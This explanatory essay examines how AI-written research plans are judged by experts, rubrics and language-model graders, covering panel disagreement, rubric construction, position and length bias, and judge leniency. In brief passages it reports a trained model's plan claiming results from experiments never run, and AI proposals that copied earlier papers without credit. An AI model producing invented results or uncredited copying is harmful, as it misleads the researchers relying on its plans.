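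The scientists also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own. Bao and colleagues measured resemblance with a language-processing model that gives texts with the same meaning a similarity of 1. An increase of 0.1 in similarity went with ratings 0.34 points higher for probability, 0.23 higher for feasibility and 0.32 lower for novelty. Using the weights above, these rating differences would raise willingness by about 0.10 points. Resemblance added another 0.13 points that the ratings did not explain, for a total of about 0.23.

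Not all of this is bias. The authors had already tested their own hypotheses, so they may have had good reason to think a similar one was true. They also had the equipment and skills to pursue it. But on a panel choosing plans for other people, the same preference would favor whatever the panelists already work on.

Senior scientists were slightly less willing to pursue the hypotheses, although they did not rate them as less novel, feasible or probable. Willingness fell by 0.16 points from the bottom to the top of the citation ranking. Everyone knew that AI had written the hypotheses, so the difference may reflect reluctance to use AI. Such reluctance would largely cancel out when an expert compares two AI-written plans, as in the Meta study, but not when an expert compares an AI-written plan with a human one and can tell which is which.

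Other panels may have the opposite preference. Baig and colleagues had five language models score the TASTE pairs for novelty and tractability, and the safety researchers tended to prefer the proposals that the models rated more novel and less tractable. Their preferences correlated with the novelty scores at 0.36 to 0.51. However, those scores are models' opinions, and the researchers had instructions not to worry much about whether a project would fit the time available. Still, a system that writes cautious, familiar proposals would probably do better with the biologists than with the safety researchers.

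### Novelty that nobody checked

Experts can also share a gap in knowledge. An earlier study led by Chenglei Si found that experts rated a language model's research proposals as more novel than human researchers' proposals. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, instead asked experts to assume that an AI-written document was plagiarized and look for the source.

Gupta and Pruthi had 13 experts examine 50 documents for plagiarism. Thirty-six were new proposals written with the code from Si's study, four were examples that Si's team had published, and ten were papers by The AI Scientist, a system that automates the whole research process. A score of 5 meant that the method matched one or two earlier papers point for point, and a 4 meant that much of it combined two or three earlier papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then emailed the earlier papers' authors to check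 the claims. The authors confirmed seven 5s and five 4s, or 24% of the documents. Including cases where the authors could not be reached, the figure was 36%. Two of the four published examples from Si's study were among the confirmed cases. The proposal-writing system had its own plagiarism check, which removed only about 1% of proposals.

The true rate could be higher, because the experts had limited time to search. It could also be lower, because the instructions encouraged them to find copying and researchers may be quick to see their own earlier work in a proposal. All 50 documents were AI-written, so the study does not show whether human proposals would do better under the same instructions. A score of 4 is more debatable than the confirmed 5s, which 14% of the documents received, because a lot of good research combines two or three earlier ideas, although it normally cites them.

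A larger panel would not have solved this problem if its members had also judged novelty from the text alone, because more ratings make an average more precise without correcting an error the raters share. The Meta panel avoided this problem by not rating novelty, but a plan copied from a published paper could then have scored very well, since a method that has already worked is likely to look sound.

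### What the disagreements are about

Baig and colleagues recorded their researchers' discussions and used a language model to sort 129 disagreements by main cause. The model also devised the categories, so the shares are approximate. The last column below is an interpretation of what could resolve each kind of disagreement.

| Main cause | Share | What could resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique will generalize | 23% | Doing the research |
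| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% | Agreeing on what the proposal is for |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Rereading it |
| One researcher did not know relevant earlier work | 9% | Reading that work |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | Clearer writing |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% | Clearer instructions |
| Other | 19% | |

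Misreading, confusing text and unknown earlier work make up about a third of the disagreements. A majority vote helps with these errors and gaps in information, as long as the experts don't share them. If each expert independently has a 70% chance of reaching the right answer, a majority of three will be right 78% of the time, and a majority of nine will be right 90% of the time. If each has only a 62% chance, as the first TASTE ratings suggest, three experts will be right 68% of the time, and it takes about 27 to reach 90%. A short discussion may cost less than recruiting 24 more experts.

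Two experts can disagree about proposals without either being wrong, because they weigh the same qualities differently. In one recorded discussion, a researcher preferred a simple check of whether attempts to bypass a model's safety training leave detectable traces, because it was a sensible first step. The other researcher found this too obvious and preferred a more novel proposal. They understood each other and still disagreed. More votes would only show how common each view is among the panelists.

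If seven of ten experts always prefer the more thorough plan and three always prefer the simpler one, the thorough system will win 70% of the votes on every goal. It could also win 70% if all ten experts have the same values but make frequent mistakes. A laboratory with little money should probably listen to the three in the first case and go with the majority in the second. A study can tell these cases apart by reporting each expert's win rate and by asking some experts to judge the same pair again a few weeks later. Experts with firm values will mostly repeat their choices, while those who make frequent mistakes will often change them.

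Disagreements about what will work are different from other disagreements because one side may turn out to be right. A two-to-one vote on such a question is a rough forecast, and the minority's reasons are worth keeping until there are results to compare them with.

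## How rubrics are made and what expert approval of them shows

A rubric can reduce disagreement about which qualities matter most by setting the requirements before anyone reads the plans, but someone has to choose those requirements. In the Meta study, a language model chose them using published papers, and experts then rated its choices.

### From a paper to ten requirements

Goel and colleagues gave each paper to Llama-4-Maverick, one of Meta's open-weight models, and asked for up to three "insights", meaning ideas or ways of reasoning that were new to the model. The model could return none but nearly always returned three, so it was probably not very selective. About 22,000 papers across machine learning, medicine and the other sciences produced about 63,500 candidate insights, or 2.9 per paper.

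For each insight, the model used the full paper to write a research goal and 15 rubric items. The goal had to describe the situation the paper's authors were in when they needed the insight. The items had to cover what any solution must include and important points that are easy to miss. They could not cover results, because a plan has none. They also could not cover minor details of the paper's solution, because other solutions might be valid. Llama-4-Maverick also wrote the reference solution.

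Claude-4-Sonnet then checked whether each item was important, unambiguous, challenging, plausible for a plan to fail, and about the plan rather than its outcome. It chose five items to drop because they failed these checks or overlapped with others, which left ten. It also scored the goal and the reference solution, and the candidate with the best average score became the paper's only entry in the dataset. Choosing the best candidate made little difference to training. A small model trained on the selected samples satisfied 29.7% of rubric items, versus 28.8% for one trained without this selection.

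The instructions conflict because the goal should test whether another researcher can come up with the paper's specific insight, while the rubric items should apply to any valid solution. If a problem has several good solutions and only one uses the insight, no rubric can both test for the insight and apply to all the solutions.

### Would a different good plan lose marks?

The tool-documentation rubric, for frameworks that rewrite software manuals, illustrates this conflict. The table shows how many of the three model judges passed each plan on each item.

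| Rubric item, shortened | Stated in the goal? | Untrained model's plan | Trained model's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without human help | Yes | 1 | 3 |
| Updates manuals repeatedly, using feedback | Yes | 3 | 3 |
| Fixes inconsistencies, gaps and errors | Yes | 1 | 3 |
| Handles many tools without using much more computing power or other resources | Partly | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps up as tools change | Yes | 3 | 3 |
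| Learns by trial and error | No | 0 | 3 |
| Explores varied uses of each tool | No | 0 | 0 |
| Stops editing once successive versions are similar enough | No | 0 | 0 |
| Handles complex parameter ranges, combinations and sources of error | No | 0 | 1 |
| Works with different language models | No | 0 | 0 |

The untrained model's plan received 8 of 30 possible passes, and the trained model's plan received 16. Half of that gain came from items not stated in the goal, mostly the one on trial and error.

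The untrained model's plan failed that item because it only logs calls that other models happen to make. This is a real weakness, for a reason given in Gemini-2.5-Pro's grading: if a feature's documentation is so poor that no model ever tries the feature, the problem will never show up in the logs. But trial and error is only one way to find such features. A framework could also compare the manual with the tool's source code. Either approach could pass an item that required the framework to find errors in rarely used features.

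The item on when to stop editing is harder to defend. A stopping rule makes sense if the framework revises each manual once and then leaves it alone. But the goal calls for manuals that keep up with changing tools, and a permanent loop with a good test for each edit might work just as well. The trained model's plan has such a test, adopting an edit only if it raises the success rate by more than 5% in a live trial. Gemini-2.5-Pro accepted that this would block useless edits but still failed the plan on this item, partly because it did not compare successive versions as the reference solution did. The judges were instructed that a plan need not match the reference solution.

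So a sound alternative could lose marks on perhaps one or two items out of ten, which is large compared with the differences the rubrics are used to measure. The trained model beat the untrained model on machine-learning goals by 5.8 percentage points, averaged over the jury's grades, or about 0.6 of an item per goal.

If both systems lose the same marks, the comparison between them stays fair. But a system gains an advantage if its approach happens to resemble the paper's, or if the paper was in its training data. Goel and colleagues reduced the second risk for one test set by using preprints from August and September 2025, after the release of the models they were testing. The machine-learning test set came from older conference papers, so it lacks this protection.

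### What the experts approved

The panel's experts rated the importance of each rubric item on this scale:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | A must-have, without which a plan would not be good |
| 4 | Likely to be necessary for a good plan |
| 3 | A design choice or a useful extra, and a good plan may do something else |
| 2 | Unimportant, and a good plan can skip it |
| 1 | Contrary to what the goal requires |

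The average rating was 4.3, and 84% of items received at least a 4, so the experts found most of the items important. This is a good result for an automatic process. If each item received one whole-number rating, at least 46% of items must have received a 5 for the average to reach 4.3.

The other 16% amount to 1.6 items per rubric on average. By the scale's definitions, a good plan could fail these items, and satisfying an item rated 1 would make the plan worse.

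The 84% approval figure is for single rubric items, although the abstract describes it as approval of 84% of the rubrics. If each item independently had an 84% chance of approval, all ten items would pass in about 17% of rubrics (0.84¹⁰). The true share is probably higher, because weak items are likely to cluster in the same rubrics, but it could still be far below 84%.

The average also combines easy and difficult cases. An item that repeats a requirement from the goal is necessary almost by definition. Suppose that half of the items do this, as in the tool-documentation rubric, and that experts approve all of them. The approval rate x for the other half must then satisfy

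0.5 × 1 + 0.5x = 0.84

which gives x = 0.68. Under these assumptions, about a third of the items that the model added from the paper would fall short. A separate approval rate for these items would be more useful than the overall 84%, because they are the ones most likely to penalize a different approach.

### What the ratings leave out

The experts rated only the items they saw, so their ratings don't show whether the rubrics left out anything important. Another goal in the Meta study was to design an experiment testing whether a language model gets better at school mathematics when its training data include mistakes followed by corrections. Qwen-3-4B, a small model trained with rubric rewards, wrote a plan that satisfied eight of the ten rubric items according to Claude-4-Sonnet, up from four before training. But the plan also reports results from the proposed experiment, such as a 0.8%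 drop in accuracy on easy problems, although nobody had run it. The instructions for writing plans prohibited such claims, but none of the rubric items did. A supervisor would probably have sent the plan back, even if all ten items were necessary.

*Rubricon* (2026) describes a procedure that might have caught this. One model writes an answer designed to satisfy the current rubric, a reviewer lists what the answer still lacks, and another model turns the valid gaps into new items. The procedure also discards gaps that would matter only to someone using the same approach as that answer, which helps guard against items like the one on trial and error.

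*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026), which covers factual questions, looks for gaps differently. A model first reviews a draft rubric and flags items that cover only part of a longer list. It then searches for the missing knowledge from scratch, to avoid anchoring on a flawed draft. This should work best for questions that have a complete list of correct answers, and research plans have no such list.

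Anchoring could also have affected the experts in the Meta study. It is easier to agree that a sensible requirement is necessary than to think of it unprompted, and the instructions called the items "reference rubric items", which may have made them seem more authoritative. Goel and colleagues could have tested this by having the experts also rate some of the five items that Claude-4-Sonnet had rejected for each rubric, without telling them which those were. If the rejected items had also received about 84% approval, the figure would be little evidence of how well the selection worked.

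The experts' importance ratings also don't affect how much each item counts, though they could have served as weights. A plan's score is the share of the ten items it satisfies, so each item is worth a tenth. The goal requires automation and never mentions a stopping rule, but a fully automatic plan with no stopping rule scores the same as an otherwise equal plan that needs human help and has one.

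Overlapping items accidentally give some requirements extra weight. In the mathematics rubric, one item requires both versions of the experiment to use the same amount of training data, and another requires the design to minimize bias in the comparison. A plan that used unequal amounts could fail both items for the same mistake. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) warns rubric writers against punishing one error several times.

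Two experts can also agree that an item is important and still disagree about what satisfies it. The item on parameter ranges, combinations and sources of error contains three requirements. Gemini-2.5-Pro graded the trained model's plan as handling sources of error well but not the other two, and failed the plan on this item, while Claude-4-Sonnet passed it. Splitting the item into three would have made the disagreement easier to trace.

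Finally, an item can be necessary without helping to tell good plans from bad ones. Every judge gave both plans the same mark on six of the ten tool-documentation items, and only the other four separated the plans.

A more direct test is whether rubric scores rank finished work in the same order as experts do. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, using AI systems that try to reproduce figures from published papers. Twenty researchers who had completed or were working on PhDs produced 117 rankings, each of three or six attempts at the same figure, using their own judgment rather than the rubric. Falck and colleagues report that their rubric-based judge agrees with human assessments. But both the judge and the researchers could inspect the code and the resulting figures, so these attempts are probably easier to rank than plans that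 nobody has carried out.

Falck and colleagues also hid the original figure from the model that wrote the rubrics, so that the items would focus on the paper's claims rather than details such as exact values or the range of an axis. Llama-4-Maverick, by contrast, was given the paper's whole solution. Hiding the solution would probably have produced fewer items tied to one method, but it would also have given the model less information for identifying requirements that are easy to miss.

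### Grading the paper's own solution

Llama-4-Maverick wrote the reference solutions for the machine-learning validation set with access to the source paper and the rubric, and was instructed to address every rubric item. When Claude-4-Sonnet graded these solutions, they satisfied only 24.1% of the items, although the source paper's own solution should do well on a rubric made from that paper.

Goel and colleagues listed three possible reasons for a low score like this when they designed the selection step. The goal might not be specific enough to lead to the paper's solution, the rubric might be too strict or ambiguous, or the summary of the solution might be wrong. They attribute the 24.1% mainly to the summaries, which they found vague.

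Other results support this explanation. Llama-4-Maverick wrote weak plans without the paper or the rubric. Those for the machine-learning test goals satisfied only 5.7% of items under the same judge. The paper and the rubric seem to have helped it a lot, although the two figures come from different sets of goals.

The grading was also strict, because the judge checked each item against seven general guidelines and failed it for a single violation. If the checks were independent and a solution passed each one 82% of the time, it would satisfy only 0.82⁷ ≈ 25% of the items. GPT-5-Thinking, the strongest model in the study, satisfied 36.7% of the items on the machine-learning test goals.

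The low score is therefore weak evidence against the rubrics. But if the summaries were too vague to pass, nobody knows whether the papers themselves would have passed. It would be better to grade each paper's full description of its method, or a summary written by its authors. If the paper fails an item, either the item is unnecessary or the paper has a weakness, and a person could decide which.

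### Should people write the rubrics instead?

The strongest reason to use a language model to write rubrics is scale. Goel and colleagues trained on 6,872 research goals in machine learning alone, and each goal needed its own rubric. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) built *PaperBench* to test whether AI systems can replicate 20 machine-learning papers. They wrote the rubrics with the papers' authors, and each rubric took several weeks. Arora, Wei and colleagues (2025) needed 262 physicians for *HealthBench*, which has rubrics for 5,000 conversations about health.

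*PaperBench* and *HealthBench* both include features that the Meta rubrics lack. *PaperBench* gives more weight to the more important parts of a replication. Its rubrics follow the source paper closely, which is appropriate because the task is to reproduce that paper's work, whereas a research plan may solve the problem differently. In *HealthBench*, physicians gave each item between −10 and 10 points, so harmful advice loses marks. A similar penalty for invented results would have lowered the mathematics plan's score.

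Scale is a good argument for using automatic rubrics in training, but a weaker one in testing. The panel judged only 100 goals, and its experts could have spent some of their time writing their own rubric items.

Goel and colleagues also argue that finished papers are a good source of requirements, because they record what the researchers learned and the constraints they faced. Extracting requirements from a paper is easier for a model than working them out from the goal alone.

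Goel and colleagues' results also suggest that specific rubrics are useful in training. Qwen-3-4B satisfied 29.7% of rubric items on the validation set when trained with both the specific rubrics and the seven general guidelines, and 20.9% when trained with the general guidelines alone. This comparison favors the model trained on specific rubrics because the test used the same kind of rubric, so they also had model judges compare the two models' plans without any rubric. The judges preferred the plans from the model trained with specific rubrics 63.4% of the time overall, and 88.0% of the time on how well the plans addressed the requirements.

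However, those plans won only 16.2% of the time on feasibility. The rubrics may be part of the reason. Nearly every item in the tool-documentation rubric calls for another feature or capability, and none calls for a simpler design. The general guidelines include cost and effort, but the model can still earn more marks by adding components. The expert panel found the same weakness in the larger trained model.

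The best evidence for human-written rubrics comes from *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which contains 1,147 pairs of answers to requests about subjects such as coding, science and everyday questions, with a human preference for each pair. Two annotators independently wrote a rubric for each request without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer kept only the items both annotators agreed on. Model judges then chose between the answers using no rubric, a rubric they had written themselves, or the human one.

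| Model judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Accuracy here is how often a judge chose the answer that people preferred, and guessing would give 50%. For all seven models tested, accuracy was 22 to 28 percentage points higher with the human rubrics than with the models' own rubrics.

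The gap would probably be smaller for research plans. Zhang and colleagues chose difficult pairs, including many where the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. The models also wrote their rubrics from the request alone, whereas Llama-4-Maverick had a paper that solved the problem.

Still, the study shows how a plausible rubric can go wrong. One task was to write code that would translate every query from one database language into another, which isn't realistic. The human-written rubric required the answer to admit this and define which queries it would cover. The model-written rubric required particular software libraries that nobody had asked for, so it favored an answer that falsely claimed to handle everything over one that stated its limits.

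Five automatic methods recovered between 26% and 54% of the human rubric items. Between 54% and 76% of the items they produced matched no human item. An unmatched item may still be good, since the human rubrics were short and left out anything the annotators disagreed about. The method that recovered the most human items started from broad criteria that people had chosen.

Zhang and colleagues also scored how necessary each item was to the request. The human-written items averaged 3.83 and the model-written items 3.68. These scores are close even though the two kinds of rubric led to such different accuracy, which suggests that rating items one at a time can miss most of what makes a rubric useful. The 84% approval in the Meta study also comes from rating items one at a time.

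With only two items from the human rubric, Gemini-3-Flash chose the preferred answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 58.0% using its own full rubric. Eight human items raised this to 85.3%. If the same holds for research plans, experts could write two or three requirements after reading the goal but before seeing the plans or the model's list. This would add a few minutes to each 45-minute session and show how often the model's list leaves out something an expert considers essential.

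## How a language model grades a plan

Language models did most of the grading in the Meta study. Goel and colleagues prompted them either to grade one plan against a rubric or to compare two plans without a rubric. The two formats sometimes produced opposite rankings of the same two models.

### One grading call

For rubric grading, the judge receives the research goal, the ten rubric items, the reference solution and one plan. The prompt describes the reference solution as an expert's work, although Llama-4-Maverick wrote it.

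The judge starts by listing the plan's weaknesses. Goel and colleagues added this step because the smaller models they could run themselves were too lenient when they graded items directly. Listing weaknesses first made these models stricter and brought their grades closer to Claude-4-Sonnet's. This probably works because a language model's later words depend on its earlier ones, so a judge that has just written criticisms is less likely to grade the plan as having no flaws.

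The judge then takes the rubric items one at a time. For each item, it discusses the relevant part of the plan and lists which of seven general guidelines that part violates:

1. It covers everything in the rubric item.
2. It explains specifically how to do it.
3. It has no overlooked flaws.
4. It gives good reasons for the approach.
5. It avoids unnecessary cost and effort.
6. It raises no ethical problems.
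7. It is consistent with the rest of the plan.

An item counts as satisfied only if the list of violations is empty. Goel and colleagues found in early experiments that this gave better-grounded scores than asking the model directly for a yes-or-no answer or a number.

The reference solution seems to matter less than the other parts of the grader's prompt. A small model satisfied 21.7% of rubric items when it was trained with a grader that was given the reference solution, and 20.0% when it was trained with a grader that wasn't.

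### Ten items, three judges

The untrained model's plan for rewriting tool documentation shows how the scoring works. The table lists the guidelines that each judge marked as violated.

| Rubric item, shortened | Claude-4-Sonnet | Gemini-2.5-Pro | GPT-5-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without human help | none | 1, 3, 7 | 7 |
| Updates manuals repeatedly | none | none | none |
| Fixes inconsistencies, gaps and errors | none | 3 | 3, 5, 6 |
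| Handles many tools cheaply | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Keeps up as tools change | none | none | none |
| Learns by trial and error | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Explores varied uses | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Stops editing at the right time | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 5 |
| Handles complex parameters and errors | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Works with different language models | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
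| Items satisfied | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Guideline checks passed | 47 of 70 | 49 of 70 | 41 of 70 |

The judges rank differently in the last two rows. Claude-4-Sonnet marked the most items as satisfied, but Gemini-2.5-Pro found the fewest violations. One violation is enough to fail an item, and the violations Gemini found were spread over more items.

Partial credit would avoid this, but it would also reward a plan for things it never attempted. Claude-4-Sonnet wrote that the plan contained no trial-and-error method, yet listed only four violations for that item, although the prompt requires all seven in such a case. With partial credit, the plan would have earned three-sevenths of the marks for a missing feature, partly because something missing raises no ethical problems. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the plan earns nothing for the item whether the model lists four violations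 or seven.

The rule doesn't help when a judge applies a guideline inconsistently. Under the third item, GPT-5-Thinking marked an ethical violation on the grounds that the plan logs information about users without protecting their privacy. The second item depends on the same logs, but GPT-5-Thinking didn't count the problem there and passed the plan. If it had, the plan would have failed that item too, and its score would have fallen by at least half.

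The judges can also fail to follow explicit warnings. The prompt includes an instruction not to be fooled by a plan's claims about itself, but Claude-4-Sonnet still accepted this plan's claim to be fully automated.

### The same judge can reverse its verdict

For direct comparisons, the judge sees the goal and two plans in random order, with no rubric or reference solution. It picks the better plan, or calls a tie, on each of the five criteria the human experts used, and gives each plan an overall score from 1 to 10. The judge isn't asked to pick an overall winner, so the overall win rates presumably come from these scores.

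The next table compares the two formats. For each field, it compares the untrained model with the version trained on that field. The preprints come from eight quantitative fields, including physics and economics.

| | Claude-4-Sonnet | Gemini-2.5-Pro | GPT-5-Thinking | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning: rubric score before and after training | 23.2 → 30.2 | 35.6 → 40.9 | 18.1 → 23.2 | 25.6 → 31.4 |
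| Machine learning: trained model's win rate | 51.8% | 80.0% | 62.2% | 64.7% |
| Preprints: rubric score | 24.1 → 27.9 | 37.5 → 40.0 | 20.4 → 23.8 | 27.3 → 30.6 |
| Preprints: win rate | 29.3% | 64.8% | 55.9% | 50.0% |
| Medicine: rubric score | 38.8 → 43.5 | 50.6 → 54.4 | 29.3 → 37.0 | 39.6 → 45.0 |
| Medicine: win rate | 28.5% | 69.1% | 60.7% | 52.8% |

Training raised rubric scores by about 12% for the preprint plans and about 14% for the medical plans, and the scores rose with every judge. In direct comparisons, the average judge had no preference on preprints and only a slight one in medicine. Claude-4-Sonnet gave the trained model higher rubric scores in both fields but preferred the untrained model's plans about 70% of the time in direct comparisons.

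The judges' agreement on single criteria suggests why. Claude-4-Sonnet and Gemini-2.5-Pro agreed 95% of the time on which medical plan was sounder, but their kappa was only 0.07, which means the agreement expected by chance was 94.6%. Chance agreement can be that high only if both judges favored the same model, each choosing its plans at least 94% of the time. That model was almost certainly the trained one, because Goel and colleagues attribute the low kappas to the trained models winning most comparisons.

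On feasibility, Claude-4-Sonnet and GPT-5-Thinking agreed 86.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.04. For agreement to be that high and kappa that low, each must have favored the same model at least 86% of the time. This was probably the untrained model, since plans also scored lower on cost-efficiency in the rubric grades after training. Claude-4-Sonnet therefore seems to have rated the trained model's medical plans as sounder but harder to carry out, and to have given more weight to the difficulty.

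A rubric score barely reflects a plan's total cost. Cost is one of seven guidelines, and the judge applies it to one item at a time. Ten components can each be worth including and still add up to a project that nobody has time for. A judge comparing whole plans can take the total into account.

Without a human panel for preprints or medicine, nobody knows whether rubric scores or direct comparisons were closer to what specialists would have preferred. In machine learning, both matched the panel's finding that training helped. In medicine, the evidence for improvement comes mainly from rubric scores, the kind of score the model was rewarded for in training. The direct comparisons are a more independent test, and their results are much less favorable.

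### Which plan comes first

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Lianmin Zheng and colleagues, 2023) documented position bias, which is model judges' sensitivity to the order of the options they compare. This bias varies widely among more recent models. For TASTE, Baig and colleagues had 19 models estimate the probability that a researcher preferred one safety proposal to another, then swapped the order of the proposals and asked again.

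| Model | Average change after swapping | Average change when repeating the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 4 points | 4 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12 points | 9 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 points | 19 points |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 25 points | 16 points |

Fable 5 showed no measurable position bias, since its shift was no larger than its ordinary variation between runs. Qwen3.7-Max showed a measurable bias, but order explains only part of its 25 points.

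A shift of that size can easily change the winner. If a judge gives a proposal a 72.5% chance when it comes first and 47.5% when it comes second, the proposal wins only when it comes first.

Even with random order, which Goel and colleagues used for their model judges, position bias pulls the win rate toward 50%. If a judge simply chooses the first plan in 20% of comparisons, a true win rate of 70% becomes

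0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% = 66%

Baig and colleagues instead presented every pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities. This doubles the number of comparisons but cancels out a consistent preference for one position. But the models whose judgments shifted most with order still tended to match the researchers less often after averaging, with a correlation of −0.46. Order may sway these models easily because they have no strong preference between the proposals.

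Rubric grading avoids this problem because the judge sees only one plan at a time.

### Longer plans

Goel and colleagues found in early experiments that training on rubric scores made plans much longer. They say this happened because a longer plan is more likely to address any given rubric item, and because model judges tend to rate longer answers higher even when the extra text adds nothing.

The first reason applies even to a perfectly fair judge. Suppose that every 100 words of a plan have a 5% chance of satisfying a particular item (an invented figure). A plan of n words then satisfies the item with probability

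1 − 0.95^(n/100)

This is 32% for 750 words and 54% for 1,500 words, although the longer plan is no better per word.

The training penalty for exceeding the 750-word cap equaled the maximum score, so an 800-word plan that satisfied all ten items would score 0, the same as a plan within the cap that satisfied none.

Even with the cap, there is an incentive to write longer plans up to the limit. In the invented example, going from 600 to 750 words raises the score from 26% to 32%, about as much as the trained model actually gained on machine-learning goals. Comparing average plan lengths before and after training would show how much of the real gain could have come from added length. A stricter test would have the judge compare only plans of nearly equal length.

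A plan could still score higher just by including more detail. The guideline on specific explanations should limit this, but only if the judge can tell a real explanation from a string of technical terms.

### Answering the question too well

Judges can also put too much weight on how directly a proposal answers its question. Baig and colleagues told both the researchers and the models to judge a proposal's content and ignore how well it answered its question, but the models often used that criterion anyway. When two proposals answered the same question, a classifier labeled 42% of the models' justifications as based mainly on how well the proposals answered it, compared with 5% when the proposals answered different questions.

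When Baig and colleagues then hid the question, five leading models matched the researchers' preferences more often on the 18 pairs of proposals that shared a question, by an average of 17 percentage points. Their results on the other pairs did not change overall. Of all 19 models, 16 improved on the shared-question pairs, two got worse and one stayed the same.

With 18 pairs, a 17-point improvement is only about three pairs, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. It brought the five models to only about 47%, roughly what guessing would achieve. Hiding the question seems to have removed a misleading cue without improving the models' judgment.

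Hiding the question isn't a general remedy either. Models did worse without it when they scored one proposal at a time. In the Meta study, hiding the goal would make no sense, because it contains constraints that a plan must respect. The judge there should reward a plan for meeting the goal, but it may also reward a plan for repeating the goal's wording. Scoring requirements and soundness separately, as Goel and colleagues did, at least shows whether a plan does well on one and poorly on the other.

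### Passing unsound proposals

Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) built *SoundnessBench* to test whether models can reject flawed research before anyone carries it out. They started with 35,209 papers submitted to ICLR from 2022 to 2026 and kept those whose reviewers were reasonably confident and largely agreed about soundness. They left out papers with middling scores, so the remaining cases should have been relatively easy to tell apart. A language model then reduced each paper to its hypothesis and experimental plan, without the results. This produced 641 proposals that the reviewers had considered sound and 458 that they had not.

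Twelve models classified each proposal as high or low in soundness. On average, they approved 74.0% of the unsound proposals and 91.8% of the sound ones. LLaMA-3.3-70B approved 98% of the unsound proposals, while GPT-5.4, the strictest model, approved 35%.

The reviewers read the full papers, so they may have noticed problems that were not visible in the proposals. Ho and colleagues therefore had 12 machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the same text that the models saw, with one researcher per proposal. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound. Individual judgments are noisy, as the disagreements among TASTE's researchers show, but these have different weaknesses from the reviewers' judgments and give similar results.

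As a remedy, Ho and colleagues used a stricter prompt that told the models to rate soundness as low unless the idea and the experiments were clearly strong.

| | Standard prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Unsound proposals approved | 74.0% | 19.9% |
| Sound proposals approved | 91.8% | 36.2% |
| Difference | 17.8 points | 16.3 points |

The strict prompt mostly made the models reject more proposals, both sound and unsound. The difference between their approval rates for the two kinds, which measures how well they separate them, hardly changed. GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception, as its difference grew from about 25 to 39 points. A prompt can therefore improve a particular judge, but it has to be tested on labeled proposals to find out whether it does.

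Leniency also makes it harder to compare two systems, even if the judge treats them equally. Suppose 60% of one system's proposals are sound and 40% of another's are. With the standard prompt, the average model would approve 84.7% of the first system's proposals and 81.1% of the second's. The 20-point difference in quality would shrink to 3.6 points, or to 3.3 points with the strict prompt.

The models detect severe flaws. When Ho and colleagues altered 100 sound proposals so that the experiments no longer tested the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. It is worse at detecting subtler problems, which are the ones a research group most needs help finding.

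Simple rules based on a proposal's length or number of experiments rejected too many sound proposals, whereas the models were too lenient. A preference for long proposals with many experiments therefore does not fully explain the models' leniency.

The prompt in the Meta study told the judges to be as strict as possible and to look for weaknesses first, so they were not lenient in this way. But they differed greatly in strictness. The untrained model's machine-learning plans satisfied 18.1% of rubric items according to GPT-5-Thinking and 35.6% according to Gemini-2.5-Pro. A rubric score therefore means little without the name of the judge, and evaluators should not compare scores from different judges.

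### Scores that bunch together

Judges that score on a scale from 1 to 10 tend to use only a small part of it. In the direct comparisons on preprints, the trained model's plans averaged 6.92 and the untrained model's 6.83. In medicine, the averages were 7.43 and 7.18. The human experts gave similar averages, 7.89 and 7.31, so the problem is not limited to models. The scale may contribute, because its description of a 6 already fits a useful plan with some mistakes.

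Bunched scores matter most when someone uses a cut-off. Ho and colleagues also tested ScholarEval, a system that searches the literature before scoring a research idea. With a cut-off from 5 to 7 out of 10, it approved nearly every proposal. Among proposals for which it had enough coverage, it approved 73.3% of the sound ones and 65.7% of the unsound ones at a cut-off of 8.

Scores from direct comparisons have another problem, which is that they depend on the rival plan. Goel and colleagues compared one trained version of Qwen-3-4B with three others, and its average score changed each time:

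| Rival version of Qwen-3-4B | Trained version's score | Rival's score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with general guidelines only | 7.10 | 6.18 |
| Trained with specific rubrics only | 7.39 | 6.18 |
| Trained to imitate reference solutions | 8.28 | 3.93 |

The same trained version scored more than a point higher when graded beside the weakest rival. This effect can hide large differences between models. The trained Llama-3.1-8B averaged 7.52 against its own weak starting point, and the trained Qwen-3-30B averaged 7.46 against a stronger one. Yet the Llama model satisfied only 18.5% of the rubric items, compared with 31.4% for the Qwen model.

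Scores from direct comparison can show that one plan beat another, but they can't be used to rank models that faced different rivals. Scoring each plan alone avoids this problem, and allowing decimals lets the judge make finer distinctions. In TASTE, models scored single proposals to two decimal places, and for Fable 5 this worked almost as well as direct comparison. A rubric with many yes-or-no items can also spread out the scores. An evaluator who needs a cut-off should set it using proposals that experts have already judged.

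### Favoring one's own plans

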